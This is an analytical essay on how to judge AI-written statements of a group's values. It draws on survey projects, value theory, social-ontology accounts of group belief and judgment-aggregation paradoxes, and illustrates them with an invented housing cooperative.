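# Judging AI-Written Statements of a Community's Values

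## What AI-written statements of group values are, and who uses them

A group statement is a text, written on a group's behalf or about it, that says what the group values or who it is. Examples include creeds, mission statements and the opening lines of constitutions. Until recently, members or their leaders wrote these texts, often slowly and after some argument. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write many of them, wholly or partly.

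A language model writes text one word fragment at a time, calculating which fragment is likely to follow the text so far. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then use people's judgments of its answers to adjust it until it responds to requests as an assistant would. This training need not involve the particular congregation or tenants' association that a user later asks about. When it responds, the model works from the user's request (the prompt), any documents the user has pasted in, and the patterns it learned in training.

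Many Americans now read AI-written text. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about a quarter use chatbots daily and that 38% of employed adults use them for work. The published questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), gives 60% as the share who ever read the AI summaries above search results. So a person may well read a model's description of their own church or town without having asked for one.

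A group statement's content can come from members' submissions, a leader's prompt, or what the model learned in training. A single statement often mixes these sources, and readers usually cannot tell from the finished text where the content came from.

### Members' submissions

We the People, an American project timed for the country's 250th anniversary, is the most elaborate example. The Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, ran it with Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for public discussion. Over five weeks in September and October 2025, 2,409 people from every congressional district answered questions about freedom and equality in their own words, reacted to historic statements, and voted on what others had written. The Napolitan Institute (2025) counted more than 1.6 million words. Models condensed the material into short propositions, which the participants then voted on.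 A proposition entered the final declaration only if the representatives of at least two-thirds of the districts approved it, according to Scott Rasmussen, the institute's founder, in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026).

The final list had 27 propositions, most of which had the agreement of over 80% of participants. Power 107's *AI polling*, a news report on the unveiling in Philadelphia in April 2026, quotes several, including that freedom is "the power to make your own choices and control your own life". The only proposition that no district opposed was adapted from Martin Luther King Jr.'s 1963 line about judging people by the content of their character, so very little of its wording came from a model.

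Participants liked the exercise. The institute reports that 94% felt represented in the conversation. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that over 90% felt the *summary* represented their opinions, which is a different measure. In *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025), Green said that the share who felt heard by fellow Americans rose from 40% to 68% after an hour. All these numbers come from the organisers. At the unveiling, a woman in the audience called the claims "very general, feel-good" and asked how the same people would line up on gun control, immigration and January 6. Rasmussen replied that participants had been shocked by how much common ground they found, which may be true but doesn't answer her question.

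Governments collect submissions in the same way. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes Engaged California, a state programme that began with the rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. It also describes a consultation in Fort Collins, Colorado, where AI helped the city work through more than 4,000 long answers about a disputed piece of land. Canada's government used models to process the public's answers about its AI strategy. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which drafts common-ground statements for small groups. Most of these efforts produce summaries of opinion on a policy rather than statements of values, but it is easy to turn one into the other, for example by rewriting "residents want slower growth" as "we are a town that treasures its character".

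A model can misreport public comments even when it has been given the comments themselves. In Everett, Washington, a city employee asked ChatGPT for the main themes in public comments on the city's draft comprehensive plan, which guides future development. According to chat logs described in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025), the chatbot grouped 29 comments together and said they expressed "significant concerns" about the pace of development. The employee, who had read the comments, instead saw general support for more housing and higher density. ChatGPT thanked the employee and offered to revise its summary. A person can check a summary of 29 comments, but almost nobody will read 1.6 million words to check one.

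### A leader's prompt

The same logs contain a case in which, as far as the reporting shows, the group supplied nothing. In 2024 the Lummi Nation, a Native American nation in Washington State, applied for a state grant to hire a coordinator for crime victims, and Kim Lund, the mayor of nearby Bellingham, sent a letter of support. Lund's assistant had given ChatGPT the state's request for proposals, asked it to write the letter, and requested some facts about violence in native communities. About half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. One of those sentences credits the Nation with "a strong history of community leadership" and a deep commitment to its members' well-being.

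The praise may be deserved, but Sanford mentions no Lummi document in the prompt and no Lummi person in the drafting, so the model most likely based the sentence on what people generally write in letters of support. Lund told the reporter that she reads such drafts from top to bottom and regards the result as "an articulation of what I'm hoping to express". That is a reasonable standard for a mayor's letter, but it checks a sentence about the Lummi only against what the mayor wants to say.

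None of the records Sanford reviewed had a label disclosing AI use, although state guidance called for one. Staff in Everett also used ChatGPT for the mayor's speeches, and one employee asked it to rewrite a letter "using the Mayor's voice". Leaders who speak for a community have always had some freedom to attribute statements to it, and a chatbot can write those statements from a two-line request.

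### What the model absorbed in training

Sometimes neither members nor leaders provide any input, and the model describes a group from training alone. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports an experiment that isolated this case by removing user profiles, chat history and special instructions. Researchers posed as a sincere person considering a move from one religion to another, then swapped the two religions and compared how positive the answers were. The direction of the move repeatedly made a difference, across several models. The researchers decline to call this pattern bias, since religions differ in how open they are to newcomers and what they require of them, so a fair answer need not be symmetrical.

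Models can also misdescribe a group by leaving out its values. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) measured how far models bring religion into everyday ethical questions and found an average of 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. Religion came up more in answers about grief, loss and personal virtue. A believer who looks to faith for guidance in family quarrels would find that guidance mostly missing, but could not point to a false sentence. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), which concerns communities that straddle national borders, cites similar earlier findings that models can make a people seem exotic or erase a subculture even when every output is factually correct.

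Part of the cause is who wrote the training text. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), developers' quality filters shift the training text away from what members of a group write about themselves and towards what poorly informed outsiders write about them. Some researchers therefore ask members to check how models portray their group. For *TALES* (2025), participants from across India helped to classify the cultural misrepresentations in model-written stories. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compares models' portrayals with what people from each country expect to see, and acknowledges that country borders are a crude proxy for culture because region and religion cut across them. The AllFaith Benchmark applies broadly similar tests to religion.

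A statement can also seem to draw on members' submissions when it draws only on the model's training. Albergotti mentions Aaru, a company that replaces human poll respondents with simulated ones. A statement based on a thousand simulated parishioners looks like the result of a consultation, even though the model generated all the responses. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared simulated members of cultural communities with real ones and concluded that the simulations were an inadequate substitute, partly because they resembled some demographic groups more closely than others.

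### What a value is

An invented housing cooperative will help keep the terms distinct. Its 90 members jointly own their building, elect a board, and vote on large decisions, such as what to repair, whom to admit, and whether a member who goes abroad for a year may sublet.

Psychologists mostly follow Shalom Schwartz's account of values, and his questionnaires are among the most widely used in the field. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles. Fairness is a value in this sense if it matters to the cooperative's members both when they divide the heating bill and when they decide who speaks first at meetings.

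A belief is about what is true, for example that the roof will last another ten years. A preference is a choice of one thing over another, such as a green front door over a blue one. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes values from both. Schwartz does class values as beliefs, but as beliefs tied to feeling, unlike a factual belief such as the one about the roof. An identity is an account of who the group is. "We are the old dockworkers' building" can remain true, and dear to people, long after the members have stopped sharing the dockworkers' goals.

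A single preference is poor evidence of a person's values. Schwartz gives the example of someone who picks freedom of speech as the country's most important goal. That choice probably reflects tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group might also make it out of fear of the government. In the cooperative, one member votes against subletting out of worry about strangers in the stairwell, and another votes against it out of a belief that nobody should profit from shared housing. A model given only their votes would treat the two members as agreeing.

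Two more parts of the definition matter when writing down a group's values. First, values are ordered by priority, and the trade-off between those that compete in a given case guides action. Second, people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them when a choice sets two cherished values against each other (Schwartz, 2022). For example, a member may not know how much quiet matters to them until someone proposes a bar on the roof.

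Schwartz sorts values into ten broad kinds by the goal behind each. Researchers often score language models against this list or a later version of it. The goals below follow his definitions, and the examples come from the cooperative.

| Value | Goal | What a member might want |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people or resources | A say in who gets the large flats |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | A prize for the best-run building in the city |
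| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | A sauna in the basement |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | A new experiment in shared living every year |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom to knock down an inside wall |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | An empty flat for a refugee family |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one sees often | Meals for a neighbour after an operation |
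| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | The founders' supper, every autumn |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Silence after ten o'clock |
| Security | Safety and stability | A full repair fund and a gate that locks |

The ten values are arranged in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite tradition, conformity and security, while power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence. Most people hold values from opposite sides, but a single act can rarely serve both. For example, a member who knocks down the wall can't also keep the building as the founders left it.

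Yun and colleagues used such a list to test how well a model could infer people's values. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, and a model then predicted from the chats how each would answer the 19-value version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The predictions matched the participants' own answers moderately well, but were too high for self-direction and too low for tradition. Thirteen of the 20 nonetheless left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

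### The cooperative's statement

The board decides that the cooperative should have a statement of values, for its website and for applicants. The secretary invites every member to send a few lines about what the building means to them, pastes the replies into a chatbot, and adds the chair's wish for something short and warm. All three sources are now in play: the members' lines, the chair's wish, and whatever the model absorbed about how cooperatives describe themselves. It produces this:

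> We believe that a home is more than four walls. We look after one another, respect our differences and make our decisions together. We honour what earlier members built, and we stay open to new people and new ideas.

The statement reads well and probably contains nothing false. It includes benevolence and some universalism. Its last sentence includes both tradition and openness to change, which lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values, but doesn't indicate which should yield when they conflict. A member who wants to sublet and a neighbour who objects could both quote the statement in support.

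Asking people whether they agree with a set of values does not show how they rank them. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about the American ideals, 91% endorsed the one about unalienable rights, and at least 71% rated each ideal they were asked about "very important". Schwartz warns against inferring priorities from agree-or-disagree questions, and a list on which everything is very important has the same weakness, because a board cannot use it to decide what to give up. A board may not need a ranking for a welcome page, but it does need one for a text it means to consult when it admits members or spends the repair fund.

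The secretary sends the statement to the cooperative's 90 members, and 81 reply that they recognise the cooperative in it. Several add that they could not have put it so well themselves. These replies suggest that the members like the statement, but it is less clear what their approval shows.

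## What a statement of a group's values can be true to

Most of the cooperative's members recognised their building in the secretary's statement. Whether the statement is accurate depends on what one compares it with. Fidelity is how closely a group statement matches what it claims to report about the group. There are four main candidates for what it reports: the members' present attitudes, the pattern in what the group does and pays for, the commitments it has adopted by its own procedures, and what its members would accept after informed reflection. The four may coincide in a small, harmonious group, but when they differ, a sentence can match one and contradict another.

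Researchers trying to make language models reflect varied human views face a version of this problem. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who claims a model represents people has to state how it should handle those people's disagreements and whose preferences count. Only 29 of the 70 works they reviewed met their criteria for doing both. A statement of a group's values can also be about the group's conduct or promises, so its writer has more to specify.

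### Members' present attitudes

The first thing a statement of a group's values can be true to is its members' current attitudes: which views they hold, how many hold each, and how strongly. Philosophers call the simplest version of this idea the summative account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* defines it as the view that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it.

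The best way to find out what members think is usually to ask all of them, or a random sample. *The Citizen as Respondent* (Verba, 1996) defends surveys on grounds of equality. People need resources to take part in politics, and resources are unequal, so officials get a biased picture of the public from active citizens. A good survey comes closer to counting everyone equally. The cooperative's secretary had only the lines that members chose to send in, and a retired member with free evenings is more likely to send some than a nurse on night shifts.

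A statement can be right about a community as a whole and wrong about the groups within it. Suppose that half of the 90 members are long-standing and half are new, and that 36 of the long-standing members but only nine of the new ones want to keep the founders' supper. A statement that half the members want to keep the supper, especially the newcomers, gets the total right and both groups wrong. Wu and Bodhwani show with the same arithmetic that a model can match a population perfectly while reversing the views of every group within it. Some researchers therefore also check how well a statement represents groups. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a model drafts one statement for a whole political party, and simulated lawmakers say what it should keep, add or correct. After several rounds, the researchers score how well the text represents each lawmaker's viewpoint,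 and then each group of lawmakers within the party.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects to the summative account. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), she argues that when people say what a group believes, they usually don't mean a sum of private opinions. All 90 members might privately think the mayor is a fool, but that would not give the cooperative a position on the mayor. Shokri replies with a stricter majority account, in which most members must believe something in light of considerations that belong to the group, and must also believe that most of the others do. That excludes the opinion about the mayor, which has nothing to do with running a building. A writer can also avoid the dispute by writing "most of us think" instead of "we believe". Another worry is that people may partly construct their values when asked about them, which would leave less of a settled spread of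 values to report.

### What the group does and pays for

The second candidate is the ranking of goals that best explains the group's choices, especially the expensive ones. It comes from revealed preference theory in economics, which treats preferences as patterns in what people choose. McFadden (1976) applied the idea to an organisation in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*. He used the freeway routes that the California Division of Highways selected to infer a rule that the agency behaved as if it were following, including the weight it implicitly gave to indirect costs and benefits. The agency could behave this way without anyone there having the rule in mind.

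The strongest reason to look at conduct is that professing a value is easy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* reports that more than 80% of nearly 700 large companies had published official values. The researchers compared the values of 562 firms with over a million employee reviews. NOBL's *Why Organizations Don’t Live up to Their Values* recounts that they found no correlation between how much a company emphasised a value and how well its employees thought the company lived up to it. For four of the nine values, including collaboration and diversity, the correlation was weakly negative. Reviews measure conduct only indirectly, since they record what some employees noticed and chose to post, but someone who read only the published values would have learned almost nothing about which companies practised them.

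The main objection is that choices reveal values only if one also knows what the chooser believed. If the cooperative has never built a wheelchair ramp, its members may not care about access, or they may think that the planning office would refuse permission. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this objection but thinks it requires only a limited concession, which is that the theory must admit some facts about people's minds. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against this and other recent defences. Someone describing a real group can accept Thoma's concession, because minutes and budgets often show which options the members thought they had.

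The slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" is a blunter form of the same idea. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the interpretation its readers considered best, which is that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people leave it unchanged, some other purpose probably matters more to them. The post accepts that this is worth considering but objects that the slogan presents it as the only explanation. If the cooperative's lift has been broken since March, the members may be waiting for a part, or they may care more about money than about their neighbours on the fifth floor.

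Models don't reliably detect such patterns either. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether they could predict which comments each of 15 online communities would prefer, and concluded that they have difficulty recognising a community's values.

### What the group has committed itself to

The third candidate is the set of commitments that a group has formally adopted and not withdrawn. For example, a synod might approve a creed, or an annual meeting might pass a by-law.

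According to Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* (2015), people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and everyone knows that the others have done so. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily agrees, they are jointly committed to dancing, and normally neither can cancel the commitment alone. Larger groups can authorise a few people to make new commitments for everyone, as when a board binds 90 members. People can also jointly commit to valuing something "as a body", which means that they must speak and act together as a single person who held that value would. If one of them fails to, the others have the standing to demand better and to rebuke that person.

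Andersen (2017), discussing Gilbert's account in connection with scientists, points out that a group can form a collective belief that no member personally holds. Members need only have expressed willingness to let it stand as the group's belief, and it can then be hard to dislodge.

Some critics think this leaves out what matters about belief and value. In Gilbert's example, a poetry club discusses a poem and then settles on a collective opinion. Kocourek raises the problem that an individual can't simply decide to believe something, so it is puzzling that a club could. De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, objects that Gilbert treats values like any other object of belief. On Gilbert's account, a group could commit itself to solidarity in exactly the way it commits to a meeting time. De Vecchi thinks people feel values directly,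 and that a value such as solidarity plays a special part in holding a group together.

The objection is fair as a point about what it is like to share a value. It is weaker against the view that a statement can be true to a group's commitments, because a commitment determines what members may demand of one another whether or not they feel it. Cockayne (2020) makes the related argument that belonging to a group that believes in the Nicene Creed, the statement of faith that many Christian congregations recite, gives its members certain obligations. A congregation may prefer a chatbot's warmer rewrite of its creed even if the rewrite misstates what members owe each other.

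A group can also make a statement true to its commitments by adopting it. If the cooperative votes to adopt the chatbot's statement, the statement becomes one of its commitments from then on, but the vote can't make it a correct account of what members thought or did beforehand.

### Majorities that contradict each other

A writer can't always avoid choosing between members' attitudes and formal commitments by including in the statement whatever most members believe. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that majority votes don't always produce views that fit together. They were interested in groups that need such views because they have to justify themselves to their own members or to outsiders, such as a party with a programme or a church that must "give an account of itself" in public.

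Suppose the cooperative is considering discounted rents for outsiders. All 90 members agree that it should offer the discounts if and only if housing outsiders is the cooperative's purpose and it can afford the discounts. Their views divide as follows.

| Members | Housing outsiders is our purpose | We can afford discounts | We should offer discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Yes | No | No |
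| 30 | No | Yes | No |
| **Result** | **Yes, 60 to 30** | **Yes, 60 to 30** | **No, 60 to 30** |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each member's own views are consistent. Sixty people accept each premise, but only 30 accept both. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts, where a majority of judges can find that a contract existed, a majority can find that the defendant's conduct breached it, and a majority can still find the defendant not liable.

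A statement that takes a position on all three points can be consistent in only four ways:

- It can accept both premises and the discounts, which contradicts the 60 members who oppose discounts.
- It can accept the purpose but deny that the money is there, and so reject the discounts. That contradicts the 60 who think the cooperative can afford them.
- It can accept that the money is there but deny the purpose, and so reject the discounts. That contradicts the 60 who believe in the purpose.
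- It can reject all three, which contradicts two majorities.

To match the majority on all three votes, a statement would have to combine the answers yes, yes and no. All 90 members would call that a contradiction, so no consistent statement can match all three votes.

Procedures other than majority voting have the same problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every possible combination of consistent individual views, treats all members equally, and decides each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a similar result that also covers questions with many possible answers, such as amounts. In their example, three experts estimate a country's number of workers, its output per worker and its total output.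 Each expert's estimates are consistent, but the median estimates are not. Multiplying the median number of workers by the median output per worker gives €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion.

Groups escape the dilemma by giving something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the two standard procedures. A group can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, or it can vote only on the conclusion. The cooperative offers the discounts under the first procedure but not the second. List and Pettit add that people often disagree about which propositions should count as premises. A group can also let one person, such as the chair, decide.

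Voting on the premises gives some members a reason to misreport their values. If the 30 who believe in the purpose but doubt the finances vote sincerely, the cooperative will adopt discounts they oppose. If 16 of them vote against the purpose, it fails by 46 to 44, and so do the discounts. The minutes would record that the cooperative does not exist to house outsiders, although 60 members think it does. Dietrich and List prove that, at least on connected questions like these, any procedure leaves some opportunity for strategic voting if it always gives consistent results, treats members equally and is neutral between competing positions.

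Another solution is to include only points with very wide support. List and Pettit report a threshold that guarantees consistency: if members vote on *k* yes-or-no points, each point in the statement needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of them. For the cooperative's three points, that means more than two-thirds, or at least 61 members. If each point had 61 supporters, at most 29 members would reject any one of them, so at most 87 would reject something and at least three would accept everything. Since those three members' views are consistent, the statement would be too. But exactly 60 members support each point, so the secretary would have to leave out all three. By the same formula, the 27 propositions of We the People would each have needed over 96% support, and most had over 80%. They may well be consistent, but the threshold for including them didn't guarantee it.

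Leaving out only the awkward point is riskier. The sentence "We exist to house people from outside, and we can afford to help them" accurately states two majority views, but most readers would conclude from it that the cooperative offers discounts. A chatbot that turns members' submissions into a smooth paragraph can easily produce such a sentence without anyone having decided which majority view to drop.

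### What members would accept on reflection

One of the cooperative's premises is factual, and its accounts could settle it. If the accounts show that it can afford the discounts, everyone who believes in the purpose has reason to support them, and the vote becomes 60 to 30 in favour. If they show that it can't, all 90 members have reason to oppose them. Either way, the contradiction disappears. The fourth candidate is this informed view, which a statement could aim at instead of the present one.

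The idea comes from ideal-adviser theories in ethics. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller, Lonnie, who craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who understood his condition would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton (2003), in *Facts and values*, generalises from this that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gives a similar account of reasons for action and adds that fully rational people would converge on what to want.

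This appeals to a group because the statement need not repeat its members' mistakes. If members oppose discounts for outsiders only because they misread the accounts, "we do not subsidise outsiders" is a poor guide to what they care about.

Critics of these theories point out that a fully informed person would be very different from the actual one. Someone who already knew everything wouldn't want to study the accounts, though the actual member badly needs to. Railton answers this objection by asking what the informed person would want the *actual* person to want. Smith's claim about convergence remains, and it matters more for a group than for an individual. No set of accounts can settle whether housing outsiders is the cooperative's purpose, and 90 well-informed members might go on disagreeing about it, in which case there would be no single considered view for a statement to report.

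It is also difficult to know what people would think under conditions that have never existed, and a writer could use that uncertainty to attribute almost anything to a group. The best reply is to approximate those conditions by giving members the accounts, letting them hear from applicants and the treasurer, allowing several evenings for discussion, and then asking them again. Citizens' assemblies work roughly like this. A simulation is a much weaker substitute. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) found that groups of language models showed about a third of the diversity of perspectives in human assemblies. Discussion also pushed the models' views further apart, whereas it brought the humans' views closer together. The secretary therefore can't use a chatbot's simulation of the meeting to learn what the members would conclude.

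### A hospitable group that turns people away

The cooperative's statement says "we stay open to new people". Suppose the cooperative's rules, which members adopted in 1961 and never repealed, promise a home to people with no connection to the building. In a survey, 60 of the 90 members agree that the cooperative should keep that promise. Over the past five years, ten flats have come free and 50 outsiders have applied. The board gave two of the flats to outsiders and eight to members' relatives.

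The sentence is faithful to the rules and to what most members say they want, but it is a bad description of how the board fills its flats. The rejections alone don't prove this, because even if the board had been as hospitable as possible and given all ten flats to outsiders, it would still have turned away 40 of the 50. The eight flats that went to relatives are better evidence, because the board could have given those to outsiders.

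It is still unclear what the members would accept on reflection. Many may not know the figures. Once they saw them, they might tell the board to change its practice, or they might decide that looking after relatives matters more to them and amend the rules. Someone who writes that the cooperative is hospitable "at heart" is predicting, without evidence, that the members would tell the board to change.

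Researchers have found a similar gap in real congregations. For *Religion, Race, and Discrimination* (2015), they emailed 3,120 American churches, posing as someone looking for a new church, and varied the sender's name to suggest different racial and ethnic backgrounds. According to UConn Today's *Segregated Sundays* (2015), mainline Protestant churches, which have advocated racial justice for decades, were the least likely to answer people with non-white-sounding names. Evangelical churches, which usually belong to more conservative denominations, treated people almost alike whatever their names.

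A statement that a mainline denomination stands for racial justice could match its public commitments but not how its churches answer their email. The replies are weaker evidence of what members think, since one person may answer for a whole congregation and the others may never see the message. They also don't show what a congregation would do if it learned about the pattern in these replies.

A claim that a statement is faithful to a group is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the statement is faithful to. The cooperative's secretary could do this in the statement itself: "Our rules promise a home to strangers, and most of us want to keep that promise. In the past five years, two of the ten flats that became vacant went to people with no relative here." The chair wanted something short and warm and may not like this version, but it would let applicants know what to expect.

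## What it means to state a group's values better than the group can

Several members told the cooperative's secretary that they could not have put it so well themselves. People also say this about good speeches and obituaries, and they can mean four different things by it.

A statement is *clearer* than what members wrote if it says the same thing in a way readers are less likely to misunderstand. One member wrote to the secretary, "It can't always be somebody's cousin, we said we weren't like that." A clearer version would be "Members' relatives should not get flats ahead of other applicants." A statement is *more complete* if it includes values that members hold but forgot to mention, and *more insightful* if it names something they had felt or acted on but hadn't managed to say. It may also be merely *more winning*, meaning that people enjoy reading it and like the building more afterwards.

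Clarity, completeness and insight can each bring a statement closer to members' attitudes, conduct, rules or considered views. Making a statement more appealing doesn't make it more faithful to these, and can make it less so. Most members would probably prefer "we stay open to new people" to the clear sentence about relatives, which implies that eight households got their flats unfairly. The chatbot's phrase is vaguer than the remark about cousins, so anyone who calls it better must be judging it by something other than clarity.

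### Values that people leave out

Research on decisions gives good evidence that outside help can make a statement of values more complete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked 28 business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship. The students were making that choice at the time and had a week to think about it. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 29. On average they ticked 14.8, only 6.8 of which matched anything on their own lists. They rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as the ones they had listed (6.8 versus 7.4 on a nine-point scale).

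People may tick any objective that sounds sensible. To check that the students were paying attention, the researchers added an extra objective, mentoring other employees, to the list each student rated. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't calling everything important. But they saw the extra objective only when rating, so its low score doesn't show that they would have left it unticked.

Keeney had earlier done something similar for a whole organisation, the disc-drive maker Seagate, which had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to give them a common mission. Keeney interviewed 12 executives and combined their answers into 39 objectives. The average executive had named 14 of these, and only one had named more than half. When Keeney presented the full list, the group agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve.

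A model could do the same with the replies of 90 members, but combining lists can turn one person's concern into everyone's. Only one of the 12 executives had mentioned being a good corporate citizen, yet it became one of the company's objectives. A statement can avoid this problem by giving the number of members who raised each value.

Helping people complete a list also doesn't require writing it for them. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives of equal quality when they were given category names as prompts, or when they were told that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. The secretary could have used the chatbot to ask each member, "You haven't mentioned money or noise. Do they matter to you here?"

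### Finding words for a value

Insight is harder to assess than completeness because finding words for a value may change it. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor based his account of this on what he called strong evaluation, which *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces to a 1976 essay. People evaluate strongly when they judge their desires as worthy or unworthy, for example as generous or petty. Choosing between two cakes only by how much one wants each is weak evaluation.

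According to Taylor, someone who articulates a strong evaluation is trying to express something confused or half-formed, and the words they find partly shape it. In his example, a person struggling to stop overeating may see the struggle as a matter of dignity and self-control, or may come to see it as a trade between two satisfactions, cake now and health later. The second description may change the experience so that the craving no longer feels shameful. Taylor still holds that some descriptions are worse than others because they are shallow or self-deceiving, and that a person can be wrong about a feeling their words help to form.

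Suppose members of the cooperative have grumbled about subletting for years, and someone finally says, "Nobody should make money out of a home we own together." Members who thought they disliked strangers on the stairs may realise that profit was bothering them. Their objections may then change, so that they don't mind a member lending a flat to a stranger for free but do mind a member letting one to a friend at a markup.

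On Taylor's account, then, a statement that no member of a group could have written can still be faithful to the group's values. People can hold a value without having the skill to articulate it. But when members read the statement and say "yes, that's it", they may be recognising a value they already held or adopting a new one.

A group can partly test whether a draft describes a value its members already held or gives them a new one. Before anyone sees the draft, each member writes down a few past decisions that seemed right or wrong. If the draft explains those judgements better than the members' own statements do, it probably describes a value they already held. If it fits only what members say after reading it, they may have taken the value from the draft.

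### Whether there is a value to find

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked a more sceptical question in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* People may have a ready answer to almost any question about their values, in which case researchers only need to ask carefully. Or they may have ready answers only about familiar matters. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values, using whatever cues they find, some of which may be manipulative.

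Lichtenstein and Slovic collected some of the best-known evidence for this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. As Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), players considered two bets:

- an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24
- a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5

Each bet is worth nine chips on average. Players chose between them and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the amounts of money when naming a price and on the chances of winning when choosing. Two economists tried to discredit the finding but replicated it. Later researchers eliminated the effect, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for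 inconsistency.

Similar reversals occur when lives are at stake. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked that programme. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Someone who based a statement of the public's values on the choices would report that people put lives first, while someone who based it on the filled-in numbers would report nearly the opposite.

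Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade ask what people have instead, if they lack preferences in the economist's sense. An experiment described by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, suggests part of an answer. People judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, compared with a standard loss of $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost the same ratios. For example, both rated a death from alcohol at about 0.9 times the standard. People apparently had a stable sense of which deaths were worse, but no dollar figure in mind. Gregory and colleagues conclude that survey designers who ask for such figures should work as architects, who build something defensible, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover what is there.

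*Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, however, found little evidence that reflection changed people's preferences about states of health, and suggests that only a minority form their preferences while answering. How many people do so probably depends on the question. Members of the cooperative are likely to have firm views on noise after ten o'clock, but few will have decided how much rent they would give up to house a refugee family.

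If members already have a view, a model may express it in words that none of them would have found, and they can check whether those words fit. If they don't yet have a view, the model's sentence is a proposal, even if it begins with "we believe", because they have no present attitude on that point for it to match. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein warn in *Knowing What You Want* (1988) that questioning can make people's opinions look clearer and more coherent than they are, and a polished paragraph could easily do the same.

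The cooperative can look for such cases by asking about a priority in two ways. Half the members could choose between a wheelchair ramp and a cheaper repair to the courtyard. The other half could say what price for the ramp would make the two equally attractive. If the answers conflict, the members need to talk before anyone writes the sentence. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums on West German energy policy in which participants were able to resolve substantial conflicts between values elicited by formal and informal methods.

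### When a group lacks the concept

The philosopher Miranda Fricker provides the best case for outside help. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she argues that a group can lack the concepts to understand its own experience because its members have had too little part in shaping society's shared concepts. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job after a professor repeatedly molested her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted name for what had happened. She gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and the state rejected her claim. Wood later met other women with similar stories, and while planning a public meeting, they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

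If Fricker is right, a statement limited to what members can already say may leave out what matters most to them. A model can offer a group concepts that people elsewhere have developed. Suppose three women in the cooperative sit with sick neighbours and settle quarrels, but nobody mentions this to the secretary because it isn't on the rota. A chatbot that suggested the phrase "unpaid care" might help the women see what they do as work and ask for a share of the credit.

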